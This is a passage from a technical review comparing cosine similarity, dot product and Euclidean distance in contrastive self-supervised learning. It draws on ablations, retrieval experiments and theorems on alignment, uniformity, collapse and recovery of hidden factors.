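A rough calculation shows how badly that temperature suits a dot product. Lee's projection head outputs 2,048 numbers and ends in batch normalisation, so at the start of training each number should have a standard deviation of about 1 across the batch. The squared length of an embedding is then about 2,048, and its length about 45. Dividing the temperature by the squared length gives the dot-product loss an effective starting temperature of

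$$\frac{0.5}{2048}\approx 0.00024$$

which is about 300 times lower than the 0.07 that Wu and colleagues used. At this temperature the softmax gives nearly all its weight to the highest-scoring candidate, much as in the zero-temperature version of InfoNCE, which learned nothing useful in Wang and Liu's experiments.

The dot product also produces larger gradients. For the same angles and softmax shares, the gradient that reaches the embedding is larger by a factor of roughly the product of the two lengths, here about 2,000, but the learning rate stayed at 0.1. SimCLR was partly protected because it used the LARS optimiser, which, as *Bootstrap your own latent* explains, makes the updates to most weights independent of the overall scale of the loss, whereas Lee used ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

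Lee suggests that Euclidean distance may have beaten the dot product because it captures dissimilarity more directly. Gradient size could also explain the result. If the score was plain distance rather than squared distance, each score's gradient has length 2 at temperature 0.5, however far apart the points are. The dot product's gradient has a length of about 90.

An accuracy of 0.43% also doesn't show what went wrong. Chen and He point out that chance-level accuracy can mean either that the outputs collapsed to a constant or that the loss diverged. A dot-product run at a temperature of about 1,000 would start from nearly the same softmax as Lee's cosine run and would separate the effect of length from the effect of scale. Without such a run, the 65-point drop is good evidence against removing normalisation from a recipe built around it without retuning, but only weak evidence about how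 well a tuned dot product would perform.

### Euclidean distance can match cosine

*Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chou and Alam, 2024) did adjust the scale, and its results were very different. It compared similarity measures for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Training used about 12 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection, with 128 million samples in total, counting repeats. The batches had 4,096 pairs and the embeddings had 512 numbers. The paper then tested each model on ImageNet "zero-shot", meaning that the model picks the class whose name, written as a caption, scores highest for the image.

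Their main alternative used the squared Euclidean distance between unnormalised embeddings, divided by the number of dimensions $n$ and multiplied by a learned scale $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature:

$$\text{score}(u,v)=-\frac{\beta}{n}\,\|u-v\|^2$$

CLIP starts training at $\beta = 1/0.07$, about 14. Squared-distance models were unstable from that starting point, so Chou and Alam lowered it to 1 or less. The scale then adapted during training, as it does in CLIP. With the smaller of two network sizes, the results on ImageNet were as follows:

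| Similarity in the loss | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| cosine (CLIP) | 27.92% |
| negative angle | 27.80% |
| negative squared distance | 27.66% |
| negative distance | 26.03% |
| negative squared distance, with entailment loss | 28.97% |

Cosine, angle and squared Euclidean distance reached almost the same accuracy. Replacing the cosine with the angle changes how steeply the score falls as two embeddings move apart, but still ranks pairs in the same order. Squared distance matched the accuracy of the other two without fixing the length of the embeddings.

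The last row is EuCLIP, the version Chou and Alam recommend. It adds a loss term, based on the idea that a caption is more general than its image, which penalises an image embedding that falls outside a cone opening outwards from the caption's embedding. In the trained model, captions lie closer to the origin than images, so an embedding's length reflects how general its content is. With a larger network, EuCLIP reached 35.17% on ImageNet compared with 34.73% for CLIP, and averaged 35.8% over 38 datasets compared with 34.9% for CLIP.

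EuCLIP's lead is small, and the comparison is slightly biased in its favour because Chou and Alam selected this version as the best of several on ImageNet before scaling it up. They also say they do not fully understand why the extra term helps. The version without that term gives a fairer comparison of cosine with distance, and it ties with CLIP. When they trained on a tenth as many samples, CLIP did better. They suggest that with so little data, confining the embeddings to a sphere may stop the model from memorising.

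Chou and Alam also found that the result can depend on the encoder's architecture. The image and text encoders normally end with a layer normalisation followed by a linear map. The normalisation fixes the vector's length before the linear map, so the embeddings can only lie on a stretched and shifted sphere. Cosine similarity ignores length, but a loss based on distance needs it, so Chou and Alam removed the final layer normalisation for EuCLIP. Putting it back lowered accuracy from 28.97% to 22.22% with the smaller network and from 35.17% to 29.48% with the larger one. Changing only the loss would therefore have made distance look clearly worse than cosine. Chou and Alam suspect that other ideas may have been unfairly rejected for the same reason.

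### Normalising only the query or only the document

Cosine divides by both lengths and the dot product by neither, which leaves two options in between. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, tested all four on text retrieval, where a system ranks documents for a query. With $\theta$ for the angle between the query $q$ and the document $d$, the two intermediate scores are

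$$\frac{q}{\|q\|}\cdot d=\|d\|\cos\theta,\qquad q\cdot\frac{d}{\|d\|}=\|q\|\cos\theta$$

Query length cannot change how a dot product ranks documents, because it scales every document's score equally, but document length can. A model trained with only the documents normalised therefore ranks by cosine after training. Its loss is still not a cosine loss, because query length acts as a separate temperature for each query during training.

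Feng and Watanabe trained three existing language encoders on questions from the search dataset MS MARCO and used the same learning rate for every similarity measure. Contriever had already been trained contrastively for retrieval, RetroMAE had been prepared for retrieval by learning to reconstruct masked text, and Qwen3-0.6B was a general-purpose language model. The table gives results on 14 BEIR datasets, which come from other domains. The score is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

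| Starting point | Cosine | Dot product | Query normalised | Document normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| RetroMAE | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 503,000 examples | 44.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| Contriever's architecture, random weights | 24.4 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 |

For the two retrieval encoders, every option that kept some information about vector length beat cosine. The gap was widest on BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, where normalising only the query raised Contriever's score from 7.4 to 12.7, a gain of 72%. The gap was much smaller on the training domain, where the scores were 57.5 and 57.0 for cosine.

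Part of query normalisation's advantage over cosine comes from the choice of temperature. Feng and Watanabe ran their main experiments at 0.05, where cosine did best on the training domain. In their temperature sweep, cosine improved on other domains at lower temperatures, while the other options barely changed. On questions that need several documents to answer, lowering the temperature from 0.05 to 0.025 raised cosine's score from 50.4 to 57.9 and query normalisation's from 57.2 to 58.3. When each method uses its best temperature for each test, query normalisation's lead shrinks to 0.4 points on those questions and 1.1 on BEIR. On BRIGHT its lead remains substantial, at 13.0 compared with 9.5. The length of document embeddings therefore carried useful information here, but less than the main results suggest.

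The result reversed when training started from random weights. Cosine beat the dot product by 11 points on BEIR, and only the version with normalised documents came close to cosine. The general-purpose Qwen model behaved similarly, and its dot-product scores were still very poor after 503,000 examples. Feng and Watanabe conclude that a model can learn to use vector length only if its pretraining has prepared it to. However, they chose the learning rates by training with cosine, which may have hurt the other options most where training was least stable.

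They also propose deciding whether to keep length by whether the task is symmetric, meaning that training and scoring treat the two inputs as interchangeable. Judging how similar two sentences are is symmetric, whereas finding a document for a query is not. One-sided normalisation makes no sense for a symmetric task, because the score of $a$ with $b$ would then differ from the score of $b$ with $a$. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation between Contriever's scores and human ratings was almost the same with the dot product (0.784) as with cosine (0.788), but fell to 0.413 and 0.371 when only one side was normalised.

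Cosine had a clearer advantage when CLIP models were trained on a smaller image-caption collection. CLIP's loss matches images to captions and captions to images, so it counts as symmetric under the rule. Models trained with normalisation ranked the right caption first for 38.4% of images, compared with 25.1% for models trained without it, even when the latter ranked captions by dot product. But not every loss that leaves embedding length unconstrained does worse than cosine, since Chou and Alam found that squared distance tied with it.

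In few-shot classification, an asymmetric task, a model assigns an image to one of several classes after seeing a few examples of each. Normalising only the class representations gave an average accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 72.5% for Euclidean distance, the usual choice, and 69.0% for cosine similarity.

SimCLR meets both conditions that favoured cosine in Feng and Watanabe's experiments. Its two views are interchangeable, because the loss runs in both directions, and it trains from random weights. Feng and Watanabe did not test SimCLR, so expecting cosine to work better there is an extrapolation from text and captions, but it agrees with SimCLR's own ablation.

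### Methods that never put embeddings on a sphere

Some self-supervised methods don't need unit-length embeddings because they control the embeddings in other ways. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) brings the embeddings of two views of an image together by minimising the squared Euclidean distance between them, without normalising. A second term penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1. This stops the vectors from shrinking and rules out the constant solution, in which every standard deviation would be zero. A third term penalises coordinates that duplicate one another.

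VICReg, which does not normalise its embeddings, reached 73.2% on a linear probe with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 passes through ImageNet. SimCLR, which does normalise, reached 69.3% with the same backbone and number of passes. BYOL, which also normalises, reached 73.7% with batches of 512. These methods differ in too many ways for the figures to isolate the effect of normalisation, but they show that a method can learn competitive features without unit-length embeddings, provided something else controls the scale.

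*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces VICReg's last two terms with a single term that pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, with the fit measured along random directions. A large vision transformer (ViT-H/14) trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe.

LeJEPA doesn't normalise its embeddings, but if training achieves its target, a standard Gaussian distribution, almost all of them end up near a sphere. A vector drawn from this distribution in $d$ dimensions has a length close to $\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In 512 dimensions, the length is about 22.6, give or take 3%. Cosine and Euclidean distance would then rank neighbours in nearly the same way.

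### What ablations can establish

An ablation measures the effect of one change within one training recipe. A single success is enough to show that a component is unnecessary. For example, SimSiam can avoid collapse without cosine, and a model can match CLIP without unit-length embeddings. A failure is weaker evidence, because the researcher may have tuned the temperature, learning rate, optimiser and architecture for cosine and then tested the alternative under the same settings. Keeping those settings fixed can be unfair, since a temperature of 0.5 has a different effect on a cosine than on a dot product between vectors of length 45. A fairer test gives each measure the same tuning effort.

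Higher linear-probe accuracy for a network trained with cosine is also no evidence that cosine is the right way to compare its backbone features, which is what explainability researchers want to know. In most of the image-only experiments, the probe is trained on the backbone feature $h$, while the loss applies the similarity under test to the projected embedding $z$ or the prediction $p$. A linear probe learns its own weight for every coordinate of $h$, so it can do well even if the unweighted angle between two features means little. In Lee's ImageNet experiments, a linear probe reached 67.4%, while a vote among the 200 nearest neighbours, which relies on distances between the unweighted features, reached 51.0%.

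Feng and Watanabe tested this more directly by training retrieval models with one measure and comparing embeddings with another. When they ranked documents by cosine, models trained with only the documents normalised beat models trained with cosine by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In few-shot classification, training with one of the asymmetric measures beat training with cosine in 26 of 28 runs, even when the final comparison used cosine. Contriever trained with only the query normalised scored 33.4 when the ranking used the length of the document embeddings and 27.3 when it did not. But using this length made Qwen's ranking worse, because the model had not learned to encode relevant information in the length of its embeddings.

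Training with cosine thus did not give the best results when embeddings were compared by cosine, and the best measure after training depended on what the model had learned. These retrieval models use the same vectors that their loss compares, whereas SimCLR and SimSiam have a projection head between the features people keep and the vectors compared in the loss.

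## What theorems say about how embeddings spread over the sphere

Any loss built on cosines is lowest for some arrangement of points on the sphere. Theorems about InfoNCE describe that arrangement closely, while theorems about SimSiam mostly explain how training avoids collapsing all the points into one. Both kinds apply to the vectors used in the loss, not the backbone features $h$.

### InfoNCE splits into alignment and uniformity

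InfoNCE becomes simpler as the number of negatives grows. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, let the number of negatives $M$ go to infinity and proved that the loss separates into two parts. Write $f(x)$ for the normalised embedding of a view $x$, $y$ for the other view of the same image, $x^-$ for a view drawn at random from the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Then

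$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\big(\ell-\log M\big)=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first part depends only on positive pairs, and the second only on how the embeddings as a whole are spread.

The split follows from the loss for one view, $-s_+/\tau+\log\big(e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}\big)$, where $s_+$ and $s_k$ are the cosines with the positive and with negative $k$. Subtracting $\log M$ divides everything inside the logarithm by $M$. The positive's term inside the logarithm then vanishes as $M$ grows, and the sum over negatives becomes an average over a random sample, which converges to the average over all the data. Because cosines are bounded, no single exponential can prevent this convergence. The error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt M$.

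The first part is lowest when both views of every image have the same embedding. For the second part, Wang and Isola considered all possible distributions of points on the sphere. They showed that some distribution minimises it, and that the inner average must then be the same at every point the distribution occupies. Because the inner average is constant, the logarithm can be taken before or after the outer average, so the problem reduces to minimising the average of $e^{\cos/\tau}$ over all pairs. Up to a constant factor, this is again the Gaussian kernel, and by a classical result only the uniform distribution minimises its average.

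Wang and Isola turned the two parts into measures that anyone can compute for a trained encoder:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x^-)\|^2}$$

Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. Alignment equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity of positive pairs. With the usual setting $t=2$, uniformity is 0 when all embeddings coincide and about −3.94 when they cover the sphere evenly in 128 dimensions. With a finite set of images, no encoder can be perfect on both measures, because perfect alignment puts all views of an image at one point, and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere.

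### How well the two measures track accuracy

Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and another 217 on other images and on text, varying the loss, temperature, batch size and other settings. The encoders that did best on later tasks consistently had low alignment and uniformity losses. To test this more directly, they took an encoder trained at a poor temperature of 2.5 and continued training it on these two losses. Optimising only one made the other loss and the accuracy worse, while optimising both steadily raised accuracy.

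They also trained encoders on alignment and uniformity alone, with no InfoNCE loss. The table compares the best encoder of each kind:

| Task | InfoNCE-type loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Indoor depth prediction, squared error | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
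| Product reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

On images, the two measures can replace the softmax loss without hurting performance, but the gains are small and there are more settings to tune (the weights of the two measures and the value of $t$). On text, the contrastive loss was 3 to 4 points better. The positive pairs in text were neighbouring sentences, which differ in meaning far more than two crops of a photograph do, so pulling them together may discard more useful information. In any case, the two measures do not capture everything that makes a representation useful.

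### Why negatives settle near a right angle

For a finite set of points, a short calculation shows how far apart they can get on average. Take $N$ unit vectors and square the length of their sum. The result cannot be negative, so

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2=N+\sum_{i\neq j}u_i\cdot u_j=N+N(N-1)\,\bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine over all pairs. Rearranging gives

$$\bar c\ \ge\ -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

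with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Two vectors can reach −1 by pointing in opposite directions. Three can average −1/2, at 120 degrees to each other, and four can average −1/3, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For the 4,096 images in a SimCLR batch the limit is −0.00024. A cosine of −1 is possible for a few pairs but not as a rule, since two vectors that both point away from a third must coincide.

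In a regular simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron, every pair of the $N$ points has cosine $-1/(N-1)$. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, credit Lu and Steinerberger (2022) with the proof that InfoNCE is lowest when positive pairs coincide and the embeddings of different images form a regular simplex. But $N$ points can form a regular simplex only in $N-1$ or more dimensions, so SimCLR's 128-dimensional embeddings can form one for at most 129 images.

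With more images than that, some pairs must be closer than others. The matrix $\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$ has $d$ eigenvalues that add up to $N$, and the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared cosines, is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. The average squared cosine between different images is therefore at least

$$\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}$$

For 4,096 images in 128 dimensions this is 0.0076, a typical cosine of about 0.087 in either direction.

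Random directions spread over the sphere almost as well as an optimal arrangement. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random direction each one averages $1/d$. If the first of two random unit vectors serves as an axis, their cosine is the second vector's coordinate along it, so it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In 128 dimensions, the size of SimCLR's projected embeddings, that is 0.088, and about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.17 and 0.17. A cosine near 0 between two images in SimCLR is therefore what an even spread produces, not a sign that the loss has failed to separate them.

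The lack of room for a simplex raises SimCLR's loss very little. At temperature 0.5, with 8,190 negatives, the loss would be 7.01 if all the images in a batch formed a simplex. Under a uniform spread in 128 dimensions, Wang and Isola's two parts are −2 and about 0.016, and adding back $\log 8190$ gives a loss of 7.03.

The average cosine alone is a poor measure of spread because, as Wang and Isola point out, any distribution whose mean is zero minimises it. If half the embeddings sit at one pole of the sphere and half at the other, their average cosine is the same as for a perfect simplex, but they divide the images into only two groups. The exponential in InfoNCE penalises this arrangement heavily. At temperature 0.5, the second part of the limit is 1.33 for the two poles, compared with 0.016 for an even spread. Wang and Liu's infinite-temperature loss does not penalise it, since that loss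 depends on the negatives only through their average cosine. This may partly explain why it scored 27 points below InfoNCE.

When embeddings form a regular simplex, a photograph of a dog has the same cosine similarity to a photograph of another dog as to one of a lorry. If angles between different images reflect real similarity, that is because training falls short of this optimum or the augmentations link similar images.

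### When positive pairs cannot align, and what small batches do

Some losses compare the first view of each image only with the second views of other images. The limit on the average cosine then no longer holds automatically, because the embeddings of first views and second views can occupy different parts of the sphere. In the extreme case, every first view is embedded at the north pole and every second view at the south pole, so all negative pairs have cosine −1, as do all positive pairs.

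Lee and colleagues proved that this conflict begins exactly when the average negative cosine falls below the simplex value, which is $-1/(n-1)$ for $n$ images. The average positive cosine must then be below 1 by at least as much as the average negative cosine is below $-1/(n-1)$. InfoNCE does not reward lowering the negatives' cosines that far, because it depends only on the gaps between the positive's cosine and the negatives'. The sigmoid loss of SigLIP, an image-and-caption model, scores each pair separately. With some settings, lowering the negatives' cosines reduces this loss by more than misaligning the positives raises it, so even the best possible encoder leaves positive pairs imperfectly aligned. Lee and colleagues recommend also treating two first views, or two second views, of different images as negatives, as SimCLR already does.

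Small batches cause a different kind of over-separation. Suppose four images always train in the same two batches of two. The loss pushes the two images in each batch to opposite points, with cosine −1, although the best arrangement of all four is a regular tetrahedron, with every cosine at −1/3. Because no term in the loss compares images from different batches, the two batches may end up on perpendicular lines or on the same line, where each image coincides with one from the other batch. The average cosine is −1/3 in all three arrangements, but the variance is 0 for the tetrahedron, 0.22 for perpendicular lines and 0.89 for a shared line.

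Lee and colleagues proved the general version. For fixed batches of $m$ images out of $n$, the best encoder still aligns positive pairs perfectly and still has an average negative cosine of $-1/(n-1)$, but the variance of the negative cosines lies between

$$\frac{n-m}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n(n-m)}{(m-1)(n-1)^2}$$

Both limits grow as batches shrink. Real training reshuffles the batches, which should weaken the effect. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Cho and colleagues (2024) that minimising InfoNCE over all possible batches together gives the same optimum as one full batch.

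In networks trained with SimCLR's loss on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues measured how much the cosine similarity of negative pairs varies, and found a variance of 0.165 with batches of 32 and 0.140 with batches of 512. The variance is lower with larger batches, which agrees with the theorem, but it is far above the theorem's upper limit of about 0.03 for batches of 32 and 0.002 for batches of 512. Most of it must therefore come from something other than batch size. A variance of 0.140 is a standard deviation of 0.37, four times the value for random directions in 128 dimensions, so negatives in these networks are much less evenly spread than at the theoretical optimum.

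Lee and colleagues also added a penalty on the squared difference between each negative pair's cosine and $-1/(n-1)$. The penalty lowered the variance to between 0.09 and 0.10 and raised classification accuracy, especially with small batches. They warn that it may remove variance that reflects meaningful structure in the data. At its strongest, the penalty would force every pair of different images to have the same cosine.

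### What Gaussian objectives guarantee

Perfect alignment and uniformity are often out of reach because random crops and noise disturb some features more than others. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, worked out the compromise for embeddings that follow a Gaussian distribution. They fix the average squared length of the embeddings at 1 instead of normalising each one, and they use squared distance as the measure of closeness. With very large batches, InfoNCE then equals, up to a constant,

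$$t\,\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2-\tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma+\epsilon I)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}\big),\qquad \epsilon=\frac1{2t}$$

where $t$ is the inverse temperature and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The last two terms measure uniformity and are lowest when the embeddings have equal variance in every direction.

The alignment term works against an even spread. Torralba and Weiss show that when only the last layer is trainable, the best solution gives the most variance to the directions that augmentations disturb least, and typically none to some others. An uneven spread with some empty directions can therefore be the optimum of the loss rather than a failure of training.

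LeJEPA and VICReg use neither negatives nor normalisation, and control the spread through the statistics of the embeddings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, asked whether this leads to the same arrangement as InfoNCE. With unlimited data, it does for LeJEPA when its loss is zero, because the two views then agree and the embeddings follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose directions cover the sphere evenly.

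VICReg gives no such guarantee, because it constrains only variances and covariances. Suppose the embeddings are split evenly among the $2d$ points that lie on the coordinate axes at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Every coordinate then has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated, so VICReg's loss is zero. But in 128 dimensions there are only 256 such points, so about 195 of 50,000 images would share each one.

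Zhao and colleagues found the same ranking in small networks trained on synthetic data, with 8-dimensional embeddings. The uniformity part of InfoNCE was 0.02 above its minimum after training with InfoNCE, 0.26 above with LeJEPA and 1.38 above with VICReg. VICReg still aligned its positive pairs well, with an average cosine of 0.98. They tuned LeJEPA and VICReg only lightly, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps.

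Wang and Isola's uniformity measure depends on the width of its Gaussian kernel, which narrows as $t$ increases. According to Zhao and colleagues, keeping this measure close to its minimum keeps the uniformity part of InfoNCE proportionally close to its own minimum only if $t\ge 1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The kernel is then at least as narrow as InfoNCE's. The usual $t=2$ therefore suffices for temperatures of 0.25 and above. In their experiments at temperature 0.2, where the rule requires $t\ge 2.5$, InfoNCE's uniformity part exceeded its minimum by 0.18 at $t=1$, 0.037 at $t=2$ and 0.022 at $t=2.5$.

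Two losses with the same optimum can favour different embeddings before training reaches it. If the embeddings are still unevenly spread, adding random detail from each view smooths them out, which improves the match to a Gaussian but worsens alignment. In Zhao and colleagues' synthetic data, each view had a "style" unrelated to the content that the two views shared. LeJEPA discarded the style when its Gaussian term had a weight of 0.01 but kept much of it at 0.1. With larger batches, it began to keep style at lower weights. The threshold was between 0.1 and 0.2 for batches of 64 and between 0.01 and 0.02 for batches of 1,024. These are small controlled models, and Zhao and colleagues leave tests on natural images to later work.

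### SimSiam has no term that spreads embeddings out

*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2025) shows that the gradient of InfoNCE is zero when all embeddings coincide or lie on one line, so training can stop at collapsed embeddings. In a simulation with 50 points, gradient descent spread the points out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but collapsed them onto a line at a rate of 1. When all embeddings coincide, though, the loss is far above its minimum, and moving the embeddings of different images slightly apart lowers it.

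In SimSiam, by contrast, a constant output that the predictor maps to itself achieves the global minimum of the loss. An encoder that spreads images evenly over the sphere can do no better, so the value of the loss does not favour spread. Chen and He therefore also measured the standard deviation of each coordinate of the normalised $z$. With the stop-gradient, they found a value of about $1/\sqrt d$. This is the expected value if the coordinates all have zero mean and equal variance, because their squares add up to 1 and each variance is then $1/d$.

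This check rules out a constant output but does not establish uniformity. Suppose half the images have the embedding $(1,1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$ and the other half have its opposite. Every coordinate is then $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, so its standard deviation is exactly $1/\sqrt d$, yet the embeddings occupy only two points. SimSiam's 67.7% on the linear probe shows that its features are much more varied than that, but it doesn't measure how evenly its embeddings cover the sphere.

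Chen and He also ruled out several explanations for the lack of collapse. Batch normalisation was identical in the runs with and without the stop-gradient, and removing it from the projection head and predictor lowered accuracy to 34.6% without causing collapse. Batch size mattered little, with accuracy at 66.1% for batches of 64 and 68.1% for batches of 256. A predictor frozen at its random starting weights reached only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so the network had failed to train rather than collapsed.

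### How the predictor and stop-gradient prevent collapse

A version of SimSiam with one number per image shows why it needs both parts. Let each image have a true value with variance 1, and let each view $x$ add independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by $w$, the predictor multiplies the result by $p$, and the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction $pwx_1$ and the target $wx_2$. Collapse means $w=0$. Averaged over the data, gradient descent changes $w$ as follows:

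| Version | Rate of change of $w$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| predictor and stop-gradient | $pw(1-1.25p)$ | $w$ settles above 0 |
| predictor only | $-w(1.25p^2-2p+1.25)$ | $w$ shrinks to 0 |
| stop-gradient only ($p=1$) | $-0.25w$ | $w$ shrinks to 0 |

Because of the noise, the best prediction of one view is 0.8 times the other. With both the predictor and the stop-gradient, the predictor learns this factor, and the encoder stops changing at $p=0.8$. Starting from $w=1$ and $p=0$, training ends with $w$ at about 1.28. Without the predictor, the encoder can shrink its predictions only by shrinking $w$, which also shrinks the target, so $w$ keeps falling. Without the stop-gradient, $w$ also keeps falling, because shrinking the target now lowers the loss too and the expression in brackets is at least 0.45 for any $p$.

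*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for linear encoders and predictors. Minimising the original loss without a stop-gradient or BYOL's moving average always leads to collapse. With either of them, training has other resting points that are generally stable, meaning a network that starts close enough to one will settle there. Tian and colleagues (2021) had reached similar conclusions under stronger assumptions about the data.

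For nonlinear networks, Ponce and colleagues show that training with a stop-gradient does not generally minimise the original loss. With a squared-distance loss, it does not minimise any smooth function. They prove that SimSiam's update rule cannot be the gradient of a smooth function, because that function's mixed second derivatives would depend on the order of differentiation. Training can therefore end up somewhere other than the collapsed solution, even when that solution minimises the loss.

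The guarantee is only local. In some of Ponce and colleagues' simulations where the input was a single number, training may have ended at a trivial solution. In their experiments on video, training with either the stop-gradient or the moving average did not appear to converge within 300,000 steps, though accuracy rose for part of the training. The linear theory and the one-number example also leave out the normalisation in SimSiam's cosine.

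Two papers from 2026 explain differently how SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient prevent collapse. In the simplified dynamics of *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), adding a trainable projection like the predictor still leaves full collapse as the only resting state, while the stop-gradient makes others possible. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) emphasises the predictor. Near collapse, the predictor almost never reproduces its input exactly, so some prediction error remains, and the gradient of that error keeps changing the network's weights. The predictor cannot be enough by itself, since Chen and He's network still had its predictor when it collapsed after they removed the stop-gradient.

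None of these accounts proves that SimSiam's embeddings spread evenly. The closest evidence that Ponce and colleagues cite comes from experiments by Liu and colleagues (2022), in which BYOL and SimSiam implicitly reduced the correlation between coordinates, as VICReg does explicitly. But embeddings that occupy only two points on each axis can also have uncorrelated coordinates.

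## What theorems and simulations say about the meaning of an angle

An even spread over the sphere does not determine which images end up next to each other. If the images swapped places at random, the spread would stay the same, but nearly every angle between two particular images would change. The angles depend on which views the training treats as positive pairs. Several theorems give conditions under which this choice of pairs makes the cosine between two embeddings equal to the similarity of the hidden factors behind the two images.

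### When the loss recovers hidden factors

Suppose that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position, its colour and the lighting, determine each image. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that InfoNCE can recover these factors under three main assumptions:

- The factors of an image form a vector $s$ of length 1, and these vectors cover the unit sphere evenly.
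- The factors $s'$ of the other view in a positive pair follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around $s$, which is the sphere's version of a bell curve: $p(s'\mid s)\propto\exp(\kappa\, s\cdot s')$.
- The generator, the process that turns factors into an image, never produces the same image from two different vectors.

The concentration $\kappa$ sets how close the two views are. At $\kappa=10$, a partner with the same factors as $s$ is about 22,000 times as likely as one at a right angle to $s$, but at $\kappa=1$ it is only 2.7 times as likely.

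The proof starts from Wang and Isola's limit of unlimited negatives. Write $f(x)$ for the normalised embedding of the image $x$ that $s$ produces, and $x'$ for the image that $s'$ produces. In that limit the loss equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of the partner and the distribution that the encoder implies:

$$q(s'\mid s)\propto\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau\big)$$

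Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best encoder makes $q$ match $p$ for every pair. Suppose the temperature $\tau$ is $1/\kappa$. Setting $s'=s$ then shows that both distributions have the same normalising constant, and what remains is

$$f(x)\cdot f(x')=s\cdot s'$$

The cosine between two embeddings then equals the cosine between the hidden factors. Zimmermann and colleagues finally show that a map which preserves all these dot products must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the temperature is not $1/\kappa$, a learned scale on the encoder's output can compensate.

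Zimmermann and colleagues proved a similar result for factors that fill a box or another convex region instead of a sphere. The loss must then use the distance that describes how partners vary instead of the dot product, and training recovers the factors up to a linear map and a shift. Cosine is therefore the right measure only if the factors lie on a sphere.

### Simulations that break the assumptions

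To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues drew ten hidden factors, passed them through a random invertible network, and trained an encoder on the outputs. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the factors that a linear function of the embeddings explains. The raw outputs scored 67.0%, and an encoder trained directly on the factors scored 99.7%. In each run below, the encoder's loss assumed von Mises-Fisher partners with $\kappa=1$.

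| Factors | Partners | Assumptions hold | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spread | von Mises-Fisher, $\kappa=1$ | yes | 99.4% |
| evenly spread | von Mises-Fisher, $\kappa=10$ | no | 99.9% |
| evenly spread | Laplace noise | no | 99.9% |
| from a normal distribution | Laplace noise | no | 99.0% |

These $R^2$ scores are good evidence that the encoders approximately preserved cosines. A high $R^2$ does not usually guarantee that angles are preserved, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. But here both the factors and the embeddings lie on a sphere, and a linear map from one sphere onto another of the same size can only rotate or reflect it.

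Recovery failed when the factors as a whole were more concentrated around one point of the sphere than positives were around each anchor (the view that the loss is matching). $R^2$ dropped sharply because positives then looked no different from negatives.

The results were also much worse on rendered images. Zimmermann and colleagues made 250,000 pictures of a teapot, varying its position, rotation and colour, the colour of the ground, and the spotlight. The space of these ten factors was a box. A loss designed for a box reached an $R^2$ of 96.7%, but the usual loss on normalised embeddings reached 65.7%, and 45.5% when they also used SimCLR's crops and colour distortions to create positive pairs. The theorem's conclusion holds up when some assumptions about the noise are wrong, but not when the factor space has the wrong shape or the positive pairs are the kind that SimCLR uses.

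### Augmentations disturb some factors more than others

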